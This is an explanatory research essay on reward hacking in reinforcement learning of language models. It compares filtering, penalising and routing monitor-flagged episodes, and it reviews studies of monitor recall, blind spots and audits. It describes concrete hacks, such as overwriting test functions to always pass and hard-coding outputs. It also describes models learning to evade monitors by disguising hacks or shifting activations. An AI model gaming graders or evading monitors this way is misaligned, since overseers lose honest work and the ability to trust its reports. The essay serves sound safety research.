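# Routing reward hacks into removable parameters versus filtering them out, when the monitor misses some

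## Two ways to use a monitor that misses some cheating

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it on tasks that a program can score, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The scoring program is the grader, and its score is the reward. Graders tend to have gaps, and a model in training sometimes reward hacks, meaning it exploits a gap to earn a high reward without doing the task as intended.

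A developer who expects reward hacking can add a monitor, a second program that flags attempts that look like cheating. The monitor will miss some, and the developer must still decide what to do with the attempts it flags. The obvious option is filtering, which leaves them out of training. A newer option is routing, which trains on them but confines what the model learns from them to an added set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The developer deletes the added parameters after training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that routing can remove even cheating that the monitor misses. If they are right, and filtering cannot do the same, a developer with a mediocre monitor has a good reason to route flagged attempts instead of filtering them out.

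### How a model learns from graded tasks

An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training, also called a trajectory or rollout. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding task in which it is easy to see what a hacked episode looks like. The model gets a list of whole numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. For example, if the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, an honest answer is 44 + 19 + 35. But the model can edit both `solution.py`, which holds its expression, and `test.py`, which holds the function that checks the expression. It can therefore skip the arithmetic and replace the checking function with one that always returns True, so that the test passes and the episode earns full reward.

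Khalifa and colleagues call the reward from this test the proxy reward. They also compute a true reward from the original problem, which they never use in training, and they count an episode as a reward hack when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This works because arithmetic is easy to check. Most tasks that developers care about have no easily computed true reward, so developers need a monitor to detect hacks.

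The training method in nearly all of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer gives the model the same prompt several times, often 8 or 16, and grades every episode in the resulting group. It then gives each episode an advantage, which measures how well that episode did against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

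An episode has a positive advantage if it scored above its group's average and a negative advantage if it scored below. The training step makes the episode's text more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. This is called a policy-gradient update. The "policy" is the model, viewed as something that chooses outputs, and the gradient gives the direction in which to move each parameter.

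A group of eight episodes on the Countdown task might contain four honest failures, one honest solution and three hacks. Two of the hacks replace the checking function outright, and the third quietly deletes the rule that each number may appear only once, then solves the easier problem. The failures earn reward 0, and the other four episodes earn reward 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing episode has an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. The formula does not distinguish the honest solution from the three hacks, so the training step makes all four more likely.

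Over hundreds of steps, this can turn a rare behavior into the usual one. Khalifa and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to imitate about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% contained hacks. Its hacking rate was near zero at the start of reinforcement learning and above 96% at the end. The same model did not learn to hack when they ran reinforcement learning without the contaminated examples, so the outcome depends a good deal on whether the model ever tries the hack.

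If all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. *DAPO* (2025) avoids such groups by sampling until the batch holds only prompts with a mixture of right and wrong answers. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that when rewards are simply right or wrong, the update is the contrast between the right and the wrong episodes multiplied by the group's standard deviation. For a group of eight, that multiplier is 0.5 if four episodes pass, about 0.33 if one passes, and zero if they all pass or all fail. They put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems.

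Hacking can also produce unanimous groups. When a model hacks in every episode of a group, all eight rewards are 1, and the model learns nothing from that group, including how to do the arithmetic honestly.

### The monitor and its errors

A monitor can be a keyword search, a second language model acting as a judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Its recall is the share of hacked episodes that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged episodes that are hacks. Suppose a batch of 1,000 episodes contains 100 hacks, and the monitor flags 80 episodes, 60 of them correctly. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The developer therefore treats 40 hacks as clean and 20 honest episodes as hacks.

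A monitor's recall is hard to interpret without knowing which hacks were counted. In their version of the Countdown task, Ward and colleagues defined a monitor that flags every episode with a trivially passing test and no other kind of hack. Its recall is 100% over the hacks it can detect. Before reinforcement learning began, the model hacked in 4.7% of episodes, and trivial tests made up 2.0 of those 4.7 percentage points, so the monitor's recall over all hacks was about 43%. That figure would change during training as the mix of hacks changed. This monitor has a blind spot, meaning a recognisable kind of hack that it never flags, whereas other monitors miss hacks at random, whatever their content.

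### Three things to do with a flag

The reward penalty, an older response than filtering or routing, keeps the flagged episode in training but lowers its reward so that the model learns to avoid what it did. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, study both penalties and dropping flagged episodes, which some papers call screening. In one of their test beds, the model solves programming problems and can overwrite the function that runs the tests. When they applied a simple penalty there, using either a probe or a language-model judge, most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

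For routing, Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and attach two adapters, which are small sets of new parameters. Each adapter adds a few neurons to every layer, and together they increase the size of Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, by roughly 0.7%. One adapter holds the retained parameters, which the developer keeps for deployment, and the other holds the quarantine parameters, which are meant to absorb the hacking. (Ward and colleagues call them the RETAIN and FORGET adapters, and the whole method GRAFT.) Ablation means switching off or deleting the quarantine parameters after training. The model is called the full model before ablation and the deployed model afterwards.

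| Use of the flag | Reward of the flagged episode | Parameters that the flagged episode updates | Deleted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise | Lowered | All trainable parameters | Nothing |
| Filter | Unchanged, but unused | None | Nothing |
| Route | Unchanged | Quarantine parameters only | Quarantine parameters |

The table covers only flagged episodes. In all three cases, an unflagged episode keeps its reward and updates every trainable parameter, which under routing means both adapters.

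In the earlier group of eight, the monitor might flag the two replaced checking functions but miss the deleted rule. If the developer penalises the flagged pair by cutting their rewards to 0, the group mean falls to 0.25 and the missed hack's advantage rises from 1 to about 1.73. If the developer instead filters out the pair and computes the mean and standard deviation over the remaining six, its advantage rises to about 1.41. The honest solution gains just as much in both cases. Under routing, the missed hack also has an above-average reward, and it pushes both the retained and the quarantine parameters towards hacking.

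So no row of the table contains a rule against the unflagged hack. If routing still suppresses it, it must do so indirectly. One conjecture is that training on flagged hacks builds up general hacking features in the quarantine parameters. Training on an unflagged hack would then mostly strengthen those features and change the retained parameters less.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that, with the same monitor, the model left after ablation does less of the hacking that the monitor misses than a model trained on filtered episodes.

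A comparison of routing and filtering must use the same monitor at the same threshold, or it may only show that one monitor was better than the other. It should test the deployed model, because routing lets the full model hack freely. In the Countdown experiment, Ward and colleagues saw the full model use trivial tests in up to 38% of episodes. The comparison should count hacking that the monitor doesn't flag, which requires another way to detect it, such as a hidden test. A developer who looked only at the monitor's flags could easily mistake a model that hacks in ways the monitor misses for one that doesn't hack.

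Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made an earlier case for preferring routing to filtering in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which addresses the same problem in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Labelling harmful text is expensive at that scale, and some labels will be wrong. Larger models also learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach them a dangerous capability. The paper considers routing as a way to cope with the mislabelled text.

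Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that routing beats a reward penalty. Ward and colleagues provide good evidence for this on the Countdown task. The penalised model stopped using trivial tests but removed the constraint check in about 26% of episodes, while the deployed model after routing hardly hacked at all. This was their largest reinforcement learning experiment, but it had no filtering baseline. Their only reinforcement learning results for filtering come from six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model.

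Even if routing beats a penalty, it may not beat filtering, because a penalty can do harm that filtering cannot. Suppose all eight episodes in a group are hacks and the monitor flags five. Without intervention, all eight rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal. If a penalty cuts the five flagged rewards to 0, the three missed hacks each get an advantage of about 1.29, and training reinforces evading the monitor. If the five are filtered out instead, the remaining three still have equal rewards and provide no signal. Filtering is therefore a stronger baseline than the penalty in at least this respect, and routing has to be tested against it directly. Filtering does still reinforce the missed hack in mixed groups like the earlier one.

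The other weaker claim, that routing beats doing nothing, is easy to satisfy. If an untreated model hacks in 40% of episodes, and the monitor can detect the kinds of hack behind 30 of those 40 points, then a method that removes only the detectable kinds cuts hacking by three quarters and leaves every unflagged hack in place. Even the deletion step can account for some of the gain. Ward and colleagues ignored the monitor in one version, trained both adapters on every episode and then deleted one of them. That version hacked in roughly 22% of episodes, whereas the model with no intervention used trivial tests in the majority. An improvement over no intervention therefore doesn't show that the flags caused it, let alone that routing uses them better than filtering does.

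A model can also satisfy the claim by learning very little. Before reinforcement learning, the Countdown model hacked in only 4.7% of episodes, but it was worse at the arithmetic. A low rate of unflagged hacking is evidence for routing only if the deployed model has also got better at the task.

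## Measuring which errors the monitor makes

Developers often summarize a monitor by its accuracy, the share of episodes it labels correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between filtering and routing because it counts all errors equally, though they do very different damage. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples of deception, then tested it at several thresholds on programming episodes, in some of which the model overwrote the function that runs the tests. At the strictest threshold, the probe caught 13% of these hacks and flagged under 1% of the other episodes. At the loosest, it caught 88% of the hacks but also flagged 40% of the other episodes. Its accuracy was similar at both thresholds, 67% and 70% respectively. Filtering at the strictest threshold would leave most of the hacks in training, while filtering at the loosest would discard 40% of the episodes without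 hacks.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags. Wong and colleagues had set the loose threshold to give a rate of 10% on the probe's validation data, but the rate roughly quadrupled when they applied the probe to programming. A developer needs to calibrate the threshold on episodes from the task they are training the model on.

### A batch of 1,000 episodes

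Consider a batch with 400 hacks, 350 honest solutions and 250 honest failures. The monitor has a recall of 70% over all hacks and a false-positive rate of 5%. In whole episodes, the counts are:

| Kind of episode | In the batch | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Honest solution | 350 | 18 | 332 |
| Honest failure | 250 | 12 | 238 |
| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 690 |

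Of the 310 flagged episodes, 280 are hacks, so precision is about 90%. Accuracy is 85%. Neither figure measures the share of hacks among the rewarded episodes that stay in training, which is what matters for filtering. Of those 452 episodes, 120 are hacks, or about 27%, so the filter has removed only about half of the 53% share there would have been without it.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. Early in training, there might be only 40 hacks among 1,000 episodes. The same monitor would flag 28 of them along with 48 honest episodes, so its precision would be 37%. Most of the episodes that a filter discards, or that routing sends to the quarantine parameters, would then be honest. The monitor's accuracy would still rise to 94%, although a monitor that never flagged anything would score 96%.

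### The same recall with different misses

Suppose 280 of the 400 hacks in the table overwrite the test function and the other 120 hard-code the expected outputs. A monitor that misses hacks at random would miss about 84 overwrites and 36 hard-coded answers. A monitor that can't detect hard-coding would flag every overwrite and miss all 120 hard-coded answers. Both monitors would have the same recall, precision and accuracy.

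If a developer cuts the reward of flagged episodes from 1 to 0, every kind of hack still earns 0.3 on average under random misses. Under the blind spot, overwriting earns 0 and hard-coding earns the full 1, so the model can reliably get full reward by hard-coding. Filtering with the same blind spot also keeps reinforcing hard-coding but not overwriting. If the mix shifts to 100 overwrites and 300 hard-coded answers, recall over all hacks falls from 70% to 25% even though the monitor hasn't changed. Random misses are also easier for routing to handle, because the quarantine parameters then train on flagged examples of every kind of hack that the monitor sometimes misses.

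A monitor can have a blind spot because of how its builders defined a hack. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and labelled separately whether the model tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut worked. For example, a model that deletes one failing test but still fails another has tried a shortcut that didn't work. They measured monitors by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits reached 0.88 to 0.99 at detecting successful exploits, but 0.13 to 0.65 at detecting attempted exploits. Monitors trained on attempted exploits reached 0.96 or higher.

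Missing a failed attempt to cheat matters, even though the attempt earns no reward and isn't strictly a reward hack. The monitor may have learned to recognise success instead of cheating, and could then easily overlook the same behavior in a slightly different setting.

### Random errors against realistic monitors

Wong and colleagues tested directly whether it matters which errors the monitor makes. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, on medium and hard programming problems for 400 steps of GRPO with a group size of 16. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if correct answers fell below half their starting rate. They also measured how many problems the final model solved with the loophole closed.

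For the comparison, they built simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. These errors have no pattern for a model to learn. In the batch above, the simulated 70% monitor would flag 280 hacks and 180 honest episodes, so it would have the same recall as the monitor in the table but six times as many false positives.

The realistic monitors were the deception probe and a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. On held-out episodes from the programming task, the probe at its standard threshold had 51% recall over all hacks, a false-positive rate of about 10% and 76% accuracy. The judge had 67% recall, a 3.5% false-positive rate and 86% accuracy. Wong and colleagues used every monitor in this comparison to apply a 3-point penalty and none to filter.

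The simulated monitors at 90% and 70% suppressed hacking and improved honest performance at least as well as the realistic ones, even though the 70% monitor was less accurate than either realistic monitor. Wong and colleagues conclude that robustness and uncorrelated errors matter more than a monitor's accuracy before training.

The paper's arithmetic helps explain why the 90% monitor worked. A hack earns 0.8 points on average after penalties, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, assuming the model solves roughly 35% of problems. The same calculation for the 70% monitor gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so hacking still earns more. The 70% monitor's result therefore shows only that realistic monitors did no better than a rather bad random one, not that 70% accuracy is enough.

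Recall also confounds this comparison, because the simulated 70% monitor had higher recall than either realistic monitor, and Wong and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that raising recall suppresses hacking. The recall gap is large for the probe and small for the judge. A comparison between two judges is less affected by this problem. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both started with a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of about 4%, but models trained against them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of problems respectively. Something the initial error rates didn't capture made GLM 5.1 the more useful judge.

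A monitor can make more errors as the model trains. In the probe runs, hacking first spread through responses that the probe already scored too low. Later, the model's internal activations shifted in a way that lowered the scores further. The judge also made more errors as the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. In a separate task, where the model wrote biographies and could earn reward by inventing facts, a probe that had caught 68% of hacks in a labelled dataset caught only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

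The monitor can deteriorate even when no hacking occurs, so the hacking rate alone is not enough to detect the problem. In one run with a loose probe threshold, the penalty kept hacking at zero. The probe flagged around 60% of episodes at first, all of them honest, and almost none by the end. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of hacks, using the trained model's activations, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%.

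Monitors don't always deteriorate in this way. When Jiang and colleagues used their own monitor as a strong penalty, it stayed accurate as the model changed, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

### Results for filtering in the same study

When Wong and colleagues filtered with the deception probe, the shift in internal activations did not occur, presumably because the model no longer got any reward for lowering the probe score on a flagged episode. But models still learned to hack in ways that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

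Filtering did better in a medical chat task, in which the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The monitor was a sycophancy probe that caught 75% of all hacks but also flagged 48% of the honest episodes, and the model trained on easier questions. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. The same method reduced hacking by only 9 points in the biography task, where dropping flagged episodes did slightly worse than penalising them.

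Their most surprising filtering result was that four of the ten runs on the programming task still ended in hacking even with an error-free monitor, which dropped every hack according to the true labels. The labels counted an episode as a hack only if the model overwrote the test function and also failed to solve the problem. Episodes that overwrote the function but contained a correct solution stayed in training with full reward, so training could still reinforce the overwriting.

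### How much current monitors catch

Any monitor can catch every hack by flagging everything, so catch rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) measured catch rates at a 2% false-positive rate. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to hack in coding environments, along with versions of it that they had first trained to follow a written set of rules against gaming evaluations. The monitors were three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

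On one set of short coding problems, all three monitors caught most of the hacks. When Haiku 4.5 couldn't see the model's reasoning, though, it caught 86% of the ordinary model's hacks and 61% of the rule-trained models'. On a second set, drawn from real software repositories, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' hacks than of the ordinary model's. The difference largely disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model hacked, which suggests that the misses clustered in particular tasks. These thresholds rest on few examples. Khursheed and colleagues had 187 honest episodes for the short problems, and 2% of that is about four.

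Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, gathered 3,632 hacks by three frontier models across 331 command-line tasks and had GPT-5.4 score them. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it saw the full transcript, 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. The share of hacks it missed roughly tripled over that range, from 18% to 56%, but AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so the increase is hard to see from AUC alone. Rewriting the reasoning reduced detection most when the hack resembled legitimate work, such as a trivially simple method that happened to pass.

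In the 1,000-episode batch, which also assumes 5% false positives, hacks would make up about 18% of the rewarded episodes left after filtering if recall were 82%, and about 40% if it were 44%. But those recall rates may not carry over to a real training run, because Bercovich and colleagues obtained the hacks by instructing models to bypass the checks, whereas reinforcement learning can select for hacks that are hard for the monitor to detect.

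### Estimating recall from an audit

A developer in the middle of a training run doesn't have the table above, because nobody has labelled the 120 missed hacks. An audit can estimate their number. The auditor draws a random sample of unflagged episodes, inspects each one and scales up the share that turn out to be hacks. A second sample, from the flagged episodes, shows how many of the flags are correct. Then:

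estimated recall = flagged hacks / (flagged hacks + unflagged episodes × share of audited episodes that are hacks)

If the auditor inspects 100 of the 690 unflagged episodes and finds 17 hacks, the estimate is 117 missed hacks and a recall of about 71%. The 95% interval for the share of hacks runs from about 10% to 24%, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to 81%. Sampling only rewarded episodes, where hacks are more concentrated, can improve the estimate, but it leaves out failed attempts to hack.

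Small audits are least informative early in training. In the batch with 40 hacks, the monitor catches 28, leaving 12 among the 924 unflagged episodes. A sample of 100 unflagged episodes has about a one in four chance of containing no hacks. Finding none is still consistent with hacks making up as much as 3% of the unflagged episodes, and so with a recall as low as 50%.

An audit should also record the kind of each hack. If all 17 missed hacks in the sample are hard-coded answers while the flagged hacks are mostly overwrites, the monitor is very unlikely to be missing hacks at random. Even a sample too small to estimate recall precisely can therefore show that the monitor tends to miss a particular kind of hack. The audit should then report recall separately for each kind and be repeated on fresh episodes as the model changes.

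All of this assumes that the auditor recognises the hacks it reviews. If the auditor is a second language model that also overlooks hard-coding, it finds no missed hacks in the blind-spot case and estimates recall at 100%, when the true figure is 70%. An auditor that recognises half of the hard-coded answers would estimate recall at about 82%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around these estimates without correcting them.

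There is evidence that language models share blind spots. Wong and colleagues took three runs in which the accuracy of the judge used in training had dropped by 43%, and gave the episodes to three other judges not used in training. The accuracy of these other judges dropped by 30% to 34%. Auditing with another model would have caught only a small part of what the first judge missed.

How the auditor chooses episodes can cause a similar error. Jiang and colleagues at first sent only a screened subset of their attempts to a judge. When they widened the subset, they found 8,413 more shortcuts, about a quarter of their final total. A second language model then agreed with the labels on 95.9% of about 107,000 attempts. A blind human audit, assisted by a language model, agreed on 97.0% of 305 attempts. The human audit is smaller but arguably more informative, because two language models can agree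 because both overlooked the same thing.

The safest audits don't depend on anyone's judgment of the episode. A hidden test suite can expose a wrong solution however convincing it looks, but it won't catch an episode that both cheats and solves the problem. Khursheed and colleagues instead used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no correct solution can pass and every pass is a hack. A developer can mix these tasks into training and count how many passes the monitor flags. This measures recall only on the hacks these tasks provoke, so a monitor that catches all of them may still miss other kinds.

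## Filtering flagged episodes, and what still gets learned

Filtering needs only a small change to the GRPO training loop. At each step, the trainer:

1. samples a group of episodes for each prompt and grades them
2. runs the monitor on every episode
3. drops the flagged episodes
4. recomputes each group's mean and standard deviation from the episodes that remain
5. updates the model on those episodes.

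A group with only one episode left then contributes nothing, just like a group whose remaining episodes all passed or all failed.

A trainer can drop a flagged episode by deleting it from the batch or by masking it, which means leaving it in the batch but multiplying its contribution by zero. Either way, the episode has no direct effect on the model, but the choice can change how much weight the other episodes get. If the monitor flags half of a 256-episode batch, deleting the flagged half and averaging over the other 128 gives each remaining episode, including any missed hacks, twice the weight it would have in an average over all 256.

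In step 4, the trainer must also choose whether to subtract the mean of the remaining episodes or the mean of the full group. In the earlier group of eight, four failures earn 0, one honest solution and three hacks earn 1, and the monitor flags two of the hacks. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the mean over the six remaining episodes is 1/3. The honest solution and the missed hack each get an advantage of +2/3 and each failure gets −1/3, so the advantages sum to zero. With the full group's mean of 1/2, the two passing episodes each get +1/2 and the four failures each get −1/2, so the advantages sum to −1. The update then makes the remaining episodes less likely overall. Because the model's probabilities must add up to one, other outputs become more likely, including the flagged hacks.

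Recomputing the mean is therefore usually better, even though it gives the missed hack a larger advantage. Ward and colleagues also recompute it in their routing algorithm, so that the advantages of the episodes that update the retained parameters sum to zero.

### How fast a missed hack grows

A toy model gives a rough idea of how much filtering helps. Suppose a problem is too hard to solve honestly, so the policy either hacks, which earns 1, or fails, which earns 0. It hacks with probability p. The monitor flags a random share r of the hacks and never flags a failure. After filtering, the trainer subtracts the mean reward of the kept episodes, b, from each kept episode's reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation. It averages the update over the whole batch and uses the natural gradient, which rescales the policy gradient so that its effect does not depend on how the parameters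 encode the probabilities.

The easiest quantity to follow is the log-odds of hacking, log(p/(1 − p)), which is about −3.9 at a 2% hack rate and 0 at 50%. A hack survives the filter with probability 1 − r and then has an advantage of 1 − b, so its average contribution is (1 − r)(1 − b). A failure always survives and has an advantage of −b. Each step raises the log-odds by the learning rate η times the difference between the two:

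growth per step = η[(1 − r)(1 − b) + b]

The kept episodes are a mixture of missed hacks, in proportion p(1 − r), and failures, in proportion 1 − p. The mean reward b is therefore p(1 − r)/(1 − rp), and substituting this gives a simpler form:

growth per step = η(1 − r)/(1 − rp)

Without a filter, r is 0 and the log-odds grow by η at each step. At 90% recall, growth starts at about a tenth of that rate and speeds up as hacks become common. With η = 0.1, the model gives these times for the hack rate to rise from 2% to 50%:

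| Recall, with random misses | Steps from 2% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% (no filter) | 39 |
| 50% | 71 |
| 70% | 114 |
| 90% | 329 |
| 99% | 3,226 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The learning rate is arbitrary, and an ordinary gradient would make rare hacks grow more slowly at first. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the opposite effect, raising the advantage of a lone rewarded episode in a group of 16 from 0.94 to 3.87. Averaging over only the kept episodes also shortens the time from 329 steps to about 284 at 90% recall. Regardless of these details, higher recall delays the growth of hacks, but no recall below 100% stops it.

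The monitor has zero recall on a hack in its blind spot, so filtering doesn't slow that hack at all. Suppose the initial 2% consists of 1.8% hacks that the monitor always catches and 0.2% that it never catches. The monitor's recall over all hacks is 90%, as in the fourth row of the table, but the undetectable hack reaches 50% in about 62 steps instead of 329, even though it starts at a tenth of the rate.

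Random misses can also become less random during training. While hacks are rare, each version of a hack grows at a rate proportional to the share of its instances that the monitor misses, so a version missed 40% of the time grows four times as fast as one missed 10% of the time. Wong and colleagues found signs of selection for missed hacks when they trained against a language-model judge. In unmonitored runs, 5% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in monitored runs, and the judge was slightly worse at detecting hacks with these explanations.

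The toy model is too pessimistic about problems that the policy can sometimes solve. Suppose the policy starts with honest solutions in 20% of episodes, hacks in 2% and failures in the rest. Without filtering, honest solutions and hacks grow in proportion until the failures disappear, and hacks end up at about 9%. With 90% recall and random misses, hacks end up at about 2.3%, because honest solutions take nearly all the probability that the failures lose. If the hack is in the monitor's blind spot, it still reaches about 9%.

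### Why a penalty can push further

In the toy model, filtering can slow a hack's growth or at best stop it, because a dropped episode doesn't update the model. Penalizing flagged hacks can make hacking less common. If a flagged hack earns −c and the monitor's recall is r, the average reward for hacking is (1 − r) − cr, while failing earns 0. Hacking therefore declines if c is larger than (1 − r)/r. At 90% recall, c must exceed about 0.11, but at 40% recall it must exceed 1.5.

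Cutting the flagged reward to 0 does not achieve this, because the log-odds of hacking still grow by η(1 − r) per step. At 90% recall, the hack takes 389 steps to reach 50%, only slightly longer than under filtering. If the hack is in a blind spot, a penalty of any size has no effect on its growth in this model.

A strong penalty also gives the model more information about what the monitor detects. Wong and colleagues found that interventions that provide more of this information suppress hacking better, but that models learn to evade them more often. Filtering provides less of it, but still favors hacks the monitor misses over those it catches.

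### Filtering against penalties on programming problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two interventions in an earlier benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, which used the same model (Qwen3-4B) and the same loophole as their later study. The prompt mentions the test function, `run_tests()`, but not that the model can overwrite it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, it discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. When training ended at 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of its responses to test problems. In another 14%, it replaced the function but also solved the problem.

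They then trained three runs for each combination of monitor and intervention. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged hack kept only the small reward for properly formatted code.

With a monitor that used the true labels, the final hacking rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under filtering. With simulated monitors of 90% and 70% accuracy, the penalty also suppressed hacking better than filtering did, but it wasn't reliable. At 90% accuracy, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

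The results for realistic monitors pointed the same way. With a probe, none of the penalty runs learned to hack, but one of the filtering runs did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, two of the three filtering runs learned to hack, while the penalty still provided some protection. Across all five monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 filtering runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. This difference favors penalties, but with so few runs it could easily be due to chance. Filtering with a judge also did no better than a penalty in the later, larger study, so neither study gives much reason to expect filtering to suppress hacking more. Filtering's advantage in the benchmark was in honest performance, with filtered models solving about 2.3 percentage points more problems at equal monitor accuracy.

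The probe result seems to conflict with the later finding that realistic monitors do worse than simulated ones. The probe was only 80% accurate during training with the penalty, yet it prevented hacking better than the simulated 90% monitor. This is probably because it was trained on examples of hacking in the same programming environment, whereas the later study's standard probe was trained on examples of deception from elsewhere.

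In the benchmark, the penalty failed at 90% accuracy because it was too small. The average hack still earned 0.8 points, as calculated earlier, while a failed attempt with proper formatting earned 0.5, so hacking was the best option on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have punished false positives more.

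Filtering failed when the monitor flagged too much. In one run, the probe's accuracy fell and the filter ended up discarding more than half of the episodes. Correct answers were rare, so most of the remaining episodes had low rewards, and the few missed hacks strongly influenced the update. The judge had a similar problem. Its recall was roughly 85–95%, but its accuracy during training was only about 50%, which means it flagged many episodes that weren't hacks.

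The toy model can include these false positives. If the monitor flags a share q of failures, and the trainer averages over the kept episodes, a rare hack grows at about η(1 − r)/(1 − q) per step. With 90% recall and no false positives, the hack grows at a tenth of the unfiltered rate. If the monitor also flags half of all failures, the rate rises to a fifth. If it flags 90% of failures, the filter discards 90% of the batch without slowing the hack, so high recall alone doesn't make a filter useful.

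### When the filter drops every hack

In the toy model, the hacking rate stays where it started if the filter has perfect recall. In the benchmark it rose slowly, even though the filter removed every labelled hack. *Steering RL Training* attributes this rise to correlated behavior. Responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem stayed in training and became more common. The later study trained for twice as long, which may be why the rise was large in four of its ten runs with perfect labels.

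This effect is absent from the toy model because its strategies are separate. In a neural network, training on one response changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general growth rule for language models in reinforcement learning. As in the toy model, an episode's probability changes in proportion to its current probability, a form called replicator dynamics in evolutionary biology. But an episode's growth rate also depends on the advantages of other episodes, through a term that links each pair. A filtered hack can therefore become more likely if it is linked to rewarded episodes that the filter keeps.

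*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, also from evolutionary biology, to the problem. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on grade-school math problems with GRPO and tracked features of its internal activations. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it. After filtering, the correlation that matters is the one among the remaining episodes. If replacing the test function often accompanies correct answers in those episodes, selection can favor the habit.

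This explanation fits the benchmark, but nobody has tested it there yet. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Measuring these pressures in a filtered run could help show whether the kept episodes promote the hack.

### Learning to hack from examples without hacks

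*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, gives more direct evidence that a model can learn to hack from examples that contain no hacks, though the evidence comes from supervised training, where a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with an incorrect test case and a system prompt that encouraged hacking. They counted a response as a hack if it added a special case to pass the incorrect test. They sampled ten responses to each problem, selected ones that didn't hack, and removed any remaining hacks they found. They then trained models on the resulting 146 examples, with the encouraging prompt removed.

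GPT-4o hacked more after this training than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hacking rates, hacked less. But all the models hacked more than they did after standard training, which left the encouraging prompt in place.

One reader questioned whether the labels were perfect, since a language model had decided which responses were hacks. One of the researchers replied that she had checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. The missed hacks made up only 1–2% of the data, but that isn't obviously negligible, because a similar share primed the Countdown-Code model to hack. That model's hacking only rose sharply during reinforcement learning, though, so a few remaining hacks seem unlikely to explain an increase after supervised training alone.

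A better answer to the objection is that the researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasoned about the problem and then chose between two pieces of code, one of which contained a special case. The choice itself determined whether the response was a hack, so the researchers didn't need a judge.

The examples did contain reasoning that could encourage hacking. About half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. Training on these traces could teach a model to think about passing the tests even when the final answer is honest. Some readers suggested training on the answers alone, or rewriting the reasoning, to see whether the effect disappears, and the researchers agreed that both experiments would be valuable. Until someone runs them, it is hard to tell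 how much of the effect comes from the explicit reasoning and how much from subtler patterns in the text.

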